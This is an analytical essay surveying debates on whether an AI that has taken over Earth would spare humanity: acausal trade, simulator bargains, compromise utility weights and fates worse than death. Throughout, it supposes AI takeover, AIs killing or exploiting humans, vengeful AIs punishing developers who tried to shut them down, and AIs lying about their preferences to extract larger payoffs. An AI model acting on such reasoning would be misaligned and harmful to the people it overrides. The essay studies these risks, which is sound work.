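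### Successors of other species

In other branches, the descendants of crows, whales or elephants may have built friendly AIs, which a commenter called the corvid-god, the cetacean-god and so on. If an unaligned AI should spare humans in case humanity's successors are watching, then people should stop being cruel to crows in case the corvid-god is watching. Humans have not treated other animals as though some distant power might reward them for being kind.

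One reply was that people could wait to consider what the corvid-god wants until they were ready to build simulations themselves. But Matolcsi asks the AI to spare humans before it can build any. Someone then suggested that the AI could wait too. It could keep the humans alive until it could work out whether the trade was real, and kill them if it was not, so that it would not give up sunlight to them forever. However, most of the expected burden would come earlier, while the AI was working around living people and was not yet very smart.

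A better reply is that the corvid-god probably does not care much about crows. Humans don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, although baboons are much closer relatives. Nobody expects future humans to simulate worlds where crows industrialize and primates never get beyond baboons, just to reward crows that treat the baboons well. Human successors would have a stronger reason to care about the people of the 2020s, because some of them might be the same people. They would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families and wishing that someone had given it a reason not to, whereas no crow has ever had that thought about primates.

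Another comment suggested that nonhuman successors could outbid humanity's, because some may have had a head start of millions of years and so may have won in far more branches. In the commenter's illustration, the crocodile-like reptiles of the Triassic had a 20% chance of eventually producing their own friendly AI, while humanity's successors end up in control in only 0.01% of worlds. The reptiles' successors would then have about 2,000 times the measure of humanity's. An AI that realized this might commit itself to finding out what the dominant coalition wanted before considering humans.

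An AI that developed on Earth would find humanity's successors easier to predict than other species' successors, since it could study real humans. The commenter found it "eyebrow-raising" to treat this as a reason for the AI to trade only with humanity's successors. If an AI can trade with them in other branches at all, trading with the successors of crows or whales should be a smaller further step, and reaching much richer partners might be worth some extra work.

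The figures are invented. Wealth alone would not make the crocodiles' successors bid for Earth. With no attachment to it, they would have little reason to offer more than they would for any similar planet. They would be more dangerous if the AI skipped the auction and did what the most powerful coalition wanted.

### Aliens within reach

Soares thinks that if anyone buys humans from the AI, the most likely buyers are aliens near enough to meet it in space. He expects these aliens to have far more influence on what happens to people after a takeover than anyone who trades with the AI from another branch.

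Soares held to this view after a private debate with Matolcsi, although he gave up some other objections. He had argued that simulators would struggle to work out which AIs really existed in other branches, but Matolcsi convinced him that this was wrong. Soares then explained that the simulators could probably just wait until a species in their own territory was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that as their sample.

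But in that case, he argued, the buyers might as well act openly. Under the simulation scheme, they stay hidden, wait for the AI to give one star to the species that built it, and then reward the AI with two. They could instead openly buy the species from the AI for one star and give the species a second star to live around. Either way, the buyers spend two stars, the AI gains one, and its makers get one. The open sale requires only that the AI expect such buyers, since otherwise it would have no reason to save copies of its makers.

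The two arrangements could be very different for the people concerned. An AI that plans to sell humans doesn't have to leave them alone on Earth before the sale. It could scan their brains, turn the planet into a factory, and hand over the scans when a buyer appeared. If the nearest aliens are as far away as Matolcsi thinks, the wait might last many millions of years. Another commenter expected that even without aliens, the AI would make quick brain scans and revive humanity a few years later.

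Soares thinks that describing this as a sale also makes it easier to see who would be buying and why. Some aliens might buy humans because they had agreed to rescue civilizations that would have rescued them. But some people say they would buy aliens killed by unaligned AIs, give them nice things and teach them about friendship. They do not usually limit this to aliens who would have done the same for humans, so they would be acting on their own values rather than under an agreement. Soares suspects that many alien buyers would do so too, and their values might be nothing like kindness. They might alter humans to fit their own ideas of what creatures should be. So he expects any future that humans get in this way to be more weird than nice, though oblivion is the first outcome he suggests expecting after an intelligence explosion. He conceded to Matolcsi that his earlier arguments had wrongly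 implied that the share of aliens acting under an agreement was vanishingly small.

His example only partly supports his view. Humans who would rescue strangers unconditionally are close to the buyers one would hope for, even if the strangers had no wish to learn about friendship. The example shows that aliens could buy humans without any agreement, but it is little evidence of how many such buyers would be unkind, and nobody in this debate has observed alien preferences.

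Matolcsi would still want to run simulations alongside any open purchases. A real AI might eventually find no friendly aliens within reach and conclude that no one would buy humans from it. If it knew that civilizations also ran convincing simulations, it would still have a reason to spare humans.

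## The view that the bidders would agree on common terms

The bidders that Soares imagines competing for the AI's resources might all do better by combining their wishes into one policy that every party supports. Anyone who can predict a distant AI well enough to trade with it can presumably predict the other bidders too. Such an agreement would be broader than an insurance pool, in which civilizations agree to rescue one another from their AIs, because it would cover goals of every kind. People who wanted Earth spared would not have to win an auction, but the common policy would have to give their wishes some weight.

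### Helping those who think alike

Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each get the same letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who replies C earns each of the other nineteen players $2, while anyone who replies D earns $5 for themselves. Whatever the others choose, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. But everyone gets $38 if all choose C and only $5 if all choose D. Hofstadter also tells the players in the letter that he picked people who think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. A player who chooses C should therefore expect more of the others to choose it too, which can make C the better choice. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

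Civilizations that can never meet may face the same choice about whether to help each other. One might want to reduce suffering but have hardly any left to reduce at home. Another might want interesting art and have filled its world with it, while ignoring the suffering of its wild animals. Each could help the other's cause a lot with little loss to its own. If they reason alike, the first one's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too.

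Someone other than the recipient can return the help. In another of Oesterheld's games, people on a long list can each keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down, without knowing their own position. Nobody can repay the person above them, but each player can expect that person to reason as they do, so each should give.

Agreement on common terms would be good for a weak species. Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilization whose advisers want to destroy a primitive one and take its resources. She does not know whether stronger civilizations exist. She should refuse, because any stronger civilization that reasons as she does will probably treat hers the way she treats the primitive one. An AI that had taken over Earth could think the same way about humans. But if it learned that nothing stronger existed, it would lose this reason to spare them, unless it followed an updateless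 policy, meaning one it would have chosen before learning this.

Oesterheld would let the parties ignore only those who do not cooperate in this way at all, since every cooperator knows the rule will never hurt them. He thinks excluding anyone else would be risky, because parties who look for ways to exclude others should expect others to exclude them. Most people alive today have never heard of superrationality and might not qualify as cooperators. But it would be enough if some humans in other branches qualified and cared about the people on Earth.

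Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* covers work on it from 2017 to 2025, though the organization says it is not currently a research priority.

### A goal made from everyone's goals

In Oesterheld's version, the parties agree on a new goal, which each of them pursues at home in place of its own. It is a weighted sum:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

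Here u₁ measures how good an outcome is by the first party's standards, and λ₁ is the weight the group gives that party. The weighted sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the common goal ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does, then it must be a weighted sum, given standard assumptions about rational preferences. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and one party could even have all the weight.

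Oesterheld argues that no party should tilt the weights toward itself. Two parties in similar situations might each face many choices between a benefit for themselves and a slightly larger one for the other. Both do better if they always choose the larger benefit, but if each gives its own benefits a little more weight, both will choose the smaller ones. He is moderately confident that every tilted compromise wastes something in this way, but he has no proof.

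Parties in different universes would not need to coordinate much either. For many goals, what happens in one place adds to what happens elsewhere, so each party can pursue the common goal in its own universe without knowing what the others are doing. A party that wanted at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere would be an exception, because a second proof would be worth nothing to it.

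There may be nothing to trade, as with Soares's staple offer. In Oesterheld's example, a queen wants only paperclips, a king wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel.

Earth is a better case for compromise, because a few parties might care about it enormously and the rest hardly at all. Neither Oesterheld nor anyone else who proposes common terms puts numbers on this, but invented ones can illustrate the calculation. Suppose humanity's allies hold 1/10,000 of the total weight, and measure each party's results as a fraction of the most it could get. Suppose also that a policy of sparing every Earth that falls to an unaligned AI gives the allies a tenth of their maximum. Every party also loses one part in 100 million, Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, because the AIs' resources now serve the whole group. The weighted gain is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand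 times the loss of about 10⁻⁸, so the AIs should spare Earth.

The figure of a tenth makes sense only for a policy that covers many branches. Saving a single Earth would be worth far less to allies spread across all the branches, but the group would also lose proportionally less. If the other figures stay the same, the allies would get their way with any weight above one in ten million.

### Choosing the scale and the weights

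The thousandfold margin is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how the group compares one party's gains with another's. If a party multiplies all its scores by 100, it will still make the same choices, but its wishes will count a hundred times as much in the sum. Someone therefore has to choose a scale for each party, and that choice sets the party's weight.

The example above puts zero at getting nothing and one at getting everything. A common method called range normalization puts zero at the worst possible outcome instead. Humanity's allies might think the worst outcome, perhaps a universe full of torture, is a million times as bad as the best outcome is good. Sparing Earth would then move them only about one ten-millionth of the way up their scale, and the weighted gain would fall to 10⁻¹¹. If nobody else's scale changed, the AIs should take Earth.

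It also matters how the allies value additional space. If its value to them grew in proportion to its amount, Earth would be a vanishingly small part of everything they could get. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks human values don't scale this way, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

Oesterheld rejects range normalization because some parties would have no reason to accept it. If a beggar and a millionaire gave their goals equal weight, the millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's goals and get little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every party the same expected gain from joining, perhaps adjusted so that those who contribute more resources gain more. He leaves the exact formula to further research.

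Adjusting for resources could be very bad for humanity. If humans kept control in only one branch in a billion, and weight were proportional to resources, their allies would have a billionth of the weight. The gain from sparing Earth would then be a hundredth of the loss. People already living under an AI would have no resources, and so no weight of their own.

| Assumption | Allies' weight | Worth of sparing Earth to them | Weighted gain | Loss | Result |
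|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | Earth spared |
| Allies' scale starts at the worst outcome | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ | Earth taken |
| Weight follows resources, and humans rarely win | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | Earth taken |

When the parties settle the weights also matters. Oesterheld gives the example of two people who will share control of a cake machine tomorrow. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other prefers vanilla by the same ratio. Each will be able to send either some cake to himself or 20% more to the other, and neither knows yet which flavor the machine makes.

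Say that two people can each keep one cake or send the other 1.2, and that they won't learn the flavor until tomorrow. If they agree today that all the cake will go to whoever likes the flavor more, each has an even chance of getting 2.2 cakes of his favorite flavor or nothing. If a cake is worth 2 to him in his favorite flavor and 1 in the other, the agreement is worth 2.2 on average, compared with 1.5 if each kept his own cake. Once they learn the flavor, the one who likes it less will want different terms. An AI that has just defeated humanity is like someone who already knows the flavor, so it would accept terms that were generous to losers only if it followed updateless decision theory.

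Bostrom thinks newcomers may have little say over the terms, because the terms may already exist. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale, which might be ancient civilizations, simulators, superintelligent AIs or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, since the universe may be infinite and our world may be a simulation. Its members might share norms because advanced minds develop in similar ways, or because each models the others and adjusts its choices to theirs. They could use acausal trade to influence an AI beyond their reach.

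Bostrom is mainly advising humans, who he thinks have both moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that would be a good citizen of this larger community. The norms might allow each citizen to use some of its resources for its own purposes. The AI's discretionary share would be whatever the norms require from it, which could be most of what it controls.

These norms might not protect the weak, though. Bostrom lists several ways the host might count votes, such as by person, by civilization, by energy or by power, and warns humans not to insist on whichever seems fairest to them. He also considers a case in which alignment failures nearly always produce AIs with the same goal. If such AIs made up most of the host, it might well prefer that humanity's attempt at alignment fail too.

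### Cruel wishes and respect for boundaries

A weighted sum counts wishes whether or not they are decent. Oesterheld describes a game for twenty pure sadists in which the prizes are hours of torturing someone instead of dollars. The sadists get more torture in total if they cooperate, so the argument for cooperation applies to them as much as to anyone.

The same calculation could therefore lead the group to torture humans instead of sparing Earth. A party might value the torture of humans at a tenth of everything it could get, and granting its wish might take the same resources as sparing Earth. Humanity's allies think the torture would be as bad as sparing Earth would be good. If the cruel party had more than twice the allies' weight, the weighted total would be higher for torture than for leaving the humans alone. If humanity had no allies in the group, the cruel party would need only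 slightly more than a ten-millionth of the total weight to get its wish.

Two of Oesterheld's rules of thumb would help. He advises parties not to hurt other prominent value systems for a comparatively small gain, and he thinks that when roughly equal groups want opposite things, neither should act. But both rules protect humans only if enough of the parties care about humans.

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch expects the parties to agree on norms that would rule out many cruel wishes. He pictures a society of civilizations, each with some influence over what the whole society will tolerate, including by refusing certain kinds of trade. He thinks they would reach these norms by reasoning, since simulating one another would take far more computation.

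Critch points to a result in logic, Payor's Lemma, to show that no civilization has to guess what the others guess about its own guesses, and so on forever. Let x mean that everyone keeps a certain norm, and □x mean that there is a proof of x. The lemma starts from the condition □(□x → x) → x, which says that everyone will keep the norm if there is a proof that □x implies x. From that condition alone, x can be proved in six lines.

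Critch's main candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from the other side before crossing it, so aliens would need humanity's consent before visiting Earth. This norm is better for a weak species than a sum weighted by power, since even the weakest have boundaries. Critch also doubts that the norms would ever require a species to stop existing, because most existing species want to survive and would not have agreed to such a rule.

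Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked why civilizations would not simply merge their goals. Critch replied that merging leaves a party vulnerable, because another might exaggerate its preferences beforehand to dominate the result. The parties would also have to decide whether to add their gains, as Harsanyi does, or multiply them, as in the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining.

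Multiplying would remove the problem of scale. If one party made all its scores a hundred times larger, every product would grow a hundredfold and the ranking of the options would stay the same. An option that left any party with no gain would have a product of zero, so everyone in the group would get something if that was possible. But Nash's theory measures each party's gain relative to what it would have without a deal, and it does not specify who belongs to the group. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* assumed that the group would include everyone who honestly tried to work out the norms and keep them.

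A later reviewer of Critch's essay doubted that a paperclip maximizer that kept such norms would be kind to humans. The usual reason to treat others well is that they will then treat you well, and an AI with less to fear from others would find that less persuasive. Humans might not be advanced enough for the norms to cover them, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as cheats whom others are free to cheat. The reviewer also thought respect for boundaries was a plausible norm but far from certain. Distant civilizations might have norms that humans could never guess, such as a ban on logarithmic spirals.

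*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) develops a similar approach to morality. It considers which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would reach if they were all trying to give the same answer. A commenter on the paper considered a civilization that was happy to steal from outsiders and would find it unnatural to ask whether stealing in general is bad. If the question were split in two, everyone might agree more easily that stealing from members is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. That norm would be stable, but it would not protect humans if the parties thought of them as outsiders.

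### Whether an AI would reason this way

Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these norms, so he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety. Wei Dai added that if most civilizations lose control of their AIs, most of the parties may be unaligned AIs, which makes it even harder to guess what they would agree on.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives reasons to doubt that AIs would agree on common terms. Parties may all want a deal and still insist on different ones. Two people dividing a pie that a fight would ruin might both prefer any division to fighting, but each would like nearly all of the pie. A common answer is that everyone should demand a fair share and resist unfair demands. This works reliably only if nearly everyone does it. A party that expects others to give way can do better by demanding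 more, and by committing itself before it learns what they want.

The essay's argument also weakens the link between decisions that Oesterheld relies on. Two AIs could accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation or which evidence they notice. Oesterheld worked out how much a weaker link would matter between two parties in the same position. Each should help if

benefit to the other > loss to oneself ÷ (p − q)

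where p is the probability that the other helps if you do, and q is the probability that the other helps if you do not. If each is 80% likely to do what the other does, the benefit has to be more than five-thirds of the loss. If it were a thousand times the loss, helping would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of getting help by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. So AIs that could never agree on how to divide the universe might still do one another very cheap favors, and sparing Earth could be one of them.

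But an AI might ignore such links. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* cites an argument by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant about a learning agent whose opponent tries to imitate it. Both cooperate at first, but the agent occasionally defects at random to see what happens. The opponent cannot predict these random moves, so it keeps cooperating, and the agent gains from defecting and learns to do it.

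A commenter objected that an AI that ignored such links would lose resources, so it would have reason to commit in advance to acting as though the links mattered. The essay's author replied that training would favor commitments that cause others to behave better, but that this does not mean the AI would act the same way where it had no such influence. An AI on Earth cannot cause anyone in another branch to behave better.

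Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host is open to similar doubts. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligent AIs would want, how rational and expansionist aliens are, and how much advanced minds would think alike.

Even an AI that would eventually accept common terms might have to decide what to do with Earth before it was clever enough to work them out. If it was unwilling to wait, it would accept the terms too late to help the people living there.

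## The view that an AI might want something from humans that is worse than neglect

The AI itself might be the most dangerous claimant on humanity, because it could want something from people that would be worse for them than being ignored. An AI that used all the Sun's energy without regard for humans would leave them to freeze. Since being ignored would probably kill people, this part of the debate is largely about fates worse than death.

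Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that many people already believe some fates are worse than death. They cite a survey in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were only imagining such conditions, but some people in countries that allow euthanasia have chosen to die rather than keep living in them. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilization could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

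### Why human data matters

An AI that had learned nothing from humans would have no reason to single them out. It might burn the biosphere for fuel, treating people like any other matter. But developers train current language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for answers people like. These models learn a great deal about what people want and fear, and how to hurt them.

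One commenter on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) stressed that an AI could understand all this without caring about it. But in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi finds it plausible that training on human data will give an AI a strong preference about what should happen to humans or other sentient beings, and that people may not like that preference. He thinks this is more likely than the earlier obstacles on his list, such as the AI having no idea who might be simulating it.

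Some of these preferences would be harmless. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that wants to fill space with rats on heroin. He thinks people wouldn't value this much but wouldn't mind it either. Simulators could trade planets to this AI, just as they would to a paperclip maximizer.

### Substitutes, subjects and victims

An AI that liked having something human-like around might do better to build it than to keep actual humans. Soares calls such replacements "puppets." For example, an AI that had come to enjoy being thanked could get far more thanks from simple programs that did nothing else than from eight billion people who spend most of their time on other things.

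A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* expected much the same from an AI trying to be considerate. The commenter thought that if it cared about anything human-like, it would take some exaggerated ideal of a human as its standard. The commenter also expected that, after enough reflection, they would lose interest in the minds that happened to be alive in 2022 and care more about others that could have existed and seemed cooler. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect, and he thought most people would be skeptical of such a strong claim about human nature.

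An AI that preferred substitutes would be about as bad for the people then alive as an indifferent one, since either would use their bodies for something else. The overall outcome would be worse only if the substitutes could suffer.

An AI might also want to keep real humans without letting them be free. One commenter listed small motives an AI might have for doing something with Earth other than preserving it, such as making everyone as law-abiding as possible or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. A model trained as an assistant might come to want people to assist. It could then keep billions of them alive but make sure they never learned to manage without it.

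An AI could also ruin people by giving them what they asked for. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if someone gave them the power. Humans who tried to fulfill the wishes of a very alien species could easily make the same kind of mistake. Another participant asked why humans worried about this would not simply leave the aliens alone. Christiano granted that some utilitarians might "help" a species in a way its members considered as bad as murder, but he thought most people would ask first, learn that the species did not want this, and try something else. An AI would do the same only if it cared about what people wanted, not just how they ought to live.

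The worst thing an AI could want is to hurt people as an end in itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts a general preference for harming others as spite, along with vengefulness and hostility toward particular groups. A vengeful AI might want to punish developers who had tried to shut it down. Spite could also make an AI more willing to risk a conflict that damaged both sides.

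Human history contains many examples of cruelty that an AI could learn from. Sotala and Gloor mention the Roman gladiators, some of whom were convicted criminals, and the still widespread feeling that criminals should suffer. With better technology, people who felt this way could keep their victims alive indefinitely. It may not take much to make a model imitate the worst of this. Introducing a podcast episode, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which a tiny amount of bad code in the training data seemed to give a GPT model a destructive outlook.

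### Near misses

An AI could also cause terrible suffering because its developers almost succeeded in aligning it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, calls this a near miss in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A paperclip maximizer's goals are so far from human values that it has no interest in creating minds like ours. An AI with goals much closer to human values might create a great many such minds but get something important wrong.

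In an example that Tomasik calls SignFlip, developers give an AI a perfect description, V, of everything humans value and tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray or a programming mistake then reverses the sign, so the AI maximizes −V. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with whatever humans most want to avoid. The more accurately the developers described human values, the worse the result would be. If people had come to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too.

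Tomasik hopes SignFlip is unrealistic and thinks developers could guard against it, for instance by having independent teams each write out the goal. His other example, MisconfiguredMinds, is slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is, and the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the AI is not aiming at suffering, any given region of space would contain much less of it than under SignFlip, but the AI might fill the reachable universe with these minds.

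People sometimes make similar mistakes without AI. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, which gives hunters a reason to trap them. Tomasik cites a report that Buddhist organizations have ordered birds in bulk to release, and that hunters wait nearby to catch them again.

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show how lopsided the risk could be. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while an AI with the opposite goal would create all the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI the goal of opposing suffering would therefore do more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal was greater than one in a million. Reversing the goal of an AI meant to create happiness would do less damage if the future would otherwise contain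 little happiness, because the AI would have little to destroy. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether opposition to suffering is harmful on balance.

He also compares the risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100%. Developers would run almost no risk of a near miss if they made no attempt to align their AI or if they aligned it perfectly, and the most risk somewhere in between. Whether more alignment research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how far the research has already come.

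But Tomasik acknowledges that near misses may not be worse than other failures overall. An AI that roughly understood human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate minds in unbearable pain if it found that useful. Sotala and Gloor describe how an indifferent AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. It might build workers that feel pain because pain was the most efficient way to control them, or simulate conscious humans to study their psychology and then destroy them. Most of its victims, though, would be minds it had created rather than people already alive.

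One skeptic considered SignFlip negligible because developers would have to succeed at alignment to an extreme degree, build a system that a reversed sign could ruin, and then reverse the sign. The skeptic also expected most badly aligned AIs to have goals so strange that humans would not be the best means of satisfying them. This second argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would keep ordinary people around to mistreat them, but it is a weaker reply to MisconfiguredMinds, in which the AI designs its own victims.

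### Whether unaligned AI makes fates worse than death more likely

In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one commenter responded to Christiano's argument that an AI might be slightly kind. The commenter asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to protecting the wishes of the weak could not have other human-like desires of the same strength. It might enjoy watching its enemies suffer, or exercising arbitrary power over others. The commenter was very confused about how to think about the question, but said that, from a purely selfish point of view, it might be better if a misaligned AI killed everyone, because there would then at least be a chance of living on as a copy or simulation somewhere else.

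Christiano found it entirely plausible that an AI would care about humans in a way that conflicted with what they wanted. He had been arguing only against the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. But he did not think misaligned AI was responsible for most of the risk of astronomical suffering, and he was not even sure that it raised that risk.

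The commenter also worried that people might misunderstand Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. After reading so much about kindness, they might imagine that in the other 50% of cases everyone would live a long and happy life in a small utopia, which might not seem so bad compared with halting AI and dying of old age. Christiano replied that his estimate already included AIs with preferences incompatible with human survival, and he gave spite as an example. But an AI that wanted people to suffer might take great care to keep them alive, and this would then count as a case in which people survive.

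The worst outcomes don't require an unaligned AI. Sotala and Gloor describe future humans who play games set in enormous simulated wars, whose background characters are conscious and exist only to be hurt. Another writer thought it was becoming more likely every day that powerful people would align AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever. These examples support Christiano's view that s-risks have many causes.

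However, the total amount of suffering in the universe is a poor guide to what would happen to people on Earth. Eight billion people living out their lives in misery would be a catastrophe, but it might not count as an s-risk under Sotala and Gloor's definition, which requires suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. An AI takeover could therefore make such a catastrophe much more likely while hardly affecting the overall s-risk.

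### Whether the same data would make an AI kinder

Christiano expects training to produce much less spite in AIs than evolution produced in humans. Developers reward models for appearing kind, and a model gains nothing from being spiteful during training. If it later made threats, it would probably be using them to get something else.

The commenter who had raised the possibility of cruelty suggested two ways spite could develop anyway. Developers might train AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or try to teach them a sense of fairness or justice, which could come with a wish to punish people. Another commenter hoped that training many AIs together would make them care about others, provided that the training encouraged cooperation. Both could be right, since an AI that learned by competing would have different habits from one that learned by cooperating.

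*Niceness is unnatural* adds that humans benefit from sincerely caring about others, because people are good at noticing when someone is only pretending. If developers found it fairly easy to give an AI the same kind of concern, it might cooperate with humans and leave them a sizable portion of the stars, even if it didn't share their tastes in art or humor.

Human kindness may not be very reliable to copy, though. Another commenter argued that it depends on whom people count as part of their group, and that they have often shown none to everyone else. Gandhi rejected violence even against his enemies and Hitler committed genocide, yet millions of people with ordinary views went along with each of them. A model that learned to imitate every sort of person could behave like any of them in the right circumstances. Even if it inherited some human kindness, it might not treat humans as part of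 its group.

Someone replied to the commenter that starving people will not spare animals, but billionaires buy up farmland to make nature reserves. By that reasoning, an AI that owned galaxies should be generous. But the commenter had asked readers to imagine being able to turn all matter into descendants whom they loved as much as their own children. Any matter they used for strangers would mean fewer descendants, so they might not feel rich enough to be generous even if they owned galaxies.

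People can also hate cruelty to a species without caring whether it survives. One commenter on Soares's essay said they wished chickens well and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt this way about humans would not torture them, but it might let them die out.

Even a little kindness could prevent much of the suffering that nobody wants. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* considers what would happen if a dictator got everything he would want after learning more and thinking for longer (his "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV). The essay argues that the best design for most purposes would not involve suffering. If it did, a minuscule amount of concern would be enough to find a way around it, and hardly any humans completely lack that concern. According to the essay, the strongest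 objection is that some people would use their resources to torture an idealized version of their enemies forever.

Slight kindness could prevent most of the cruelty that humans inflict on animals. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy," since factory farms exist because they produce meat efficiently, not because anyone wants the animals to suffer. An AI that was as lazy as humans but slightly kind could avoid such cruelty with almost no effort. An AI that wanted revenge would have to give up something it valued to spare its victims, so a trillionth part of kindness would probably not stop it.

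### Bargaining with an AI that has plans for humans

Matolcsi's scheme has a problem if giving the AI what it wants would be immoral. Ten planets are a harmless reward for an AI that makes paperclips, but not for one that would fill them with tormented people. The AI might also want something from the particular humans in its world, and the simulators could not allow that without taking away those humans' freedom. If the humans were actors or unconscious replicas, the AI might lose interest in them once it found out.

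In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi would still ask this AI to leave the humans on Earth alone. The simulators would then honestly try to find a reward that was morally acceptable to them and as good to the AI as fulfilling its dreams on ten planets. His example is an AI that loves fox hunting. It would get 30 planets instead of ten but could hunt only non-sentient robot foxes, which it would find less authentic but still enjoy.

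Thirty planets of robot foxes would be a fair substitute if the AI enjoyed each one at least a third as much as a planet of real foxes. If it enjoyed them only a thousandth as much, it would need 10,000 planets, and if it did not enjoy them at all, no number would be enough.

Matolcsi also suggests a larger bargain. Even people who would not give up ten planets to save one might be horrified by what the AI was going to do with the rest of the universe. They could offer the AI quite a lot if it gave up only the things they found most objectionable.

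But he admits that some AIs might accept no meaningful compromise. Such an AI might conclude that cooperating would not get it what it wanted even if its world was a simulation, and so destroy Earth. SignFlip is the clearest example, because the AI's goal is the exact opposite of what humans value. Any bargain that made things better for humans would make them worse for the AI.

Where a bargain is possible, anyone trying to save humanity has to offer enough to outweigh what the AI itself wants from humans, as well as what everyone else wants. Suppose again that there are nine simulations for every real takeover, and that the AI gains Matolcsi's ten planets if it spares simulated humans. Suppose also that sparing real humans would lose it one planet, and that it values doing what it wants with them at another 89. It would then lose the equivalent of 90 planets by sparing humans in the real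 world, but nothing by sparing them in a simulation, because the simulators would stop it anyway. Its average loss and average gain would both be nine planets, so if it wanted the humans any more than this, ten planets would not be enough to save them.

A civilization that owned billions of planets could easily raise its offer. But humanity's friends had seemed hard to outbid because nobody else was likely to care much about Earth in particular, and an AI shaped by human data might care about humans just as intensely. It would already have humans in its power, so it could keep them by turning down every offer.

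Humans bargaining with such an AI could offer it more to accept harmless substitutes, as Matolcsi proposes, but this would give AIs a reason to lie. An AI that would have settled for 10 planets might claim to love fox hunting to get 30. Matolcsi's simulators could catch the lie by inspecting the AI's mind, but someone trading with an AI in another branch would have to predict its tastes accurately enough to avoid offering too much.

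How much the AI would demand would also depend on whether it wanted these particular humans or humans in general. An AI that wanted revenge on its developers would not accept anyone else in their place. If it wanted humans in general, it could create as many as it liked, and the people on Earth would be a tiny part of its supply, so it might let them go for little in return. Whoever bargained for their freedom would have to make sure that the AI also gave up any copies of their minds. Otherwise it could free everyone on Earth and keep the copies.

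## When one claim takes away from another

Other claimants endanger humans only if granting their wishes makes the AI less willing to spare Earth. Some gifts come from a roughly fixed amount, as the term "discretionary share" suggests, so each additional claimant leaves less for everyone else. Most trades don't work this way, because an AI that profits from one trade has no reason to refuse the next. But some claimants might want to use the same planet or the same people in incompatible ways, and then only one of them can get what it wants, however much the AI could give up.

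The budgets and offers in the following examples are invented, and are given in parts per billion of the universe the AI can reach. One part per billion is about 20 galaxies by Ord's count. The examples assume that sparing Earth delays the AI by a year, which would lose it 0.2 parts per billion on Ord's estimate and at most 10 on Matolcsi's.

### Gifts from a fixed budget

If an AI sets aside a fixed budget of a millionth of its resources, or 1,000 parts per billion, for creatures weaker than itself, sparing Earth would take 1/100 of that budget on Matolcsi's figure and 1/5,000 on Ord's. If the AI divided the budget equally, humanity could share it with 99 other claimants on Matolcsi's figure, or 4,999 on Ord's, and still have enough. Even with 1,000 claimants, humanity's share on Matolcsi's figure would cover about 36 days, slightly more than the month that Christiano thinks more likely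 than a year.

A much smaller budget would run out even if there were no other claims on it. A trillionth of the AI's resources would cover about 1.8 days of delay at Ord's rate and 53 minutes at Matolcsi's. If the AI is impatient, delay could use up a larger budget too. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers AIs for which a month's delay would be much worse than losing a millionth of their resources.

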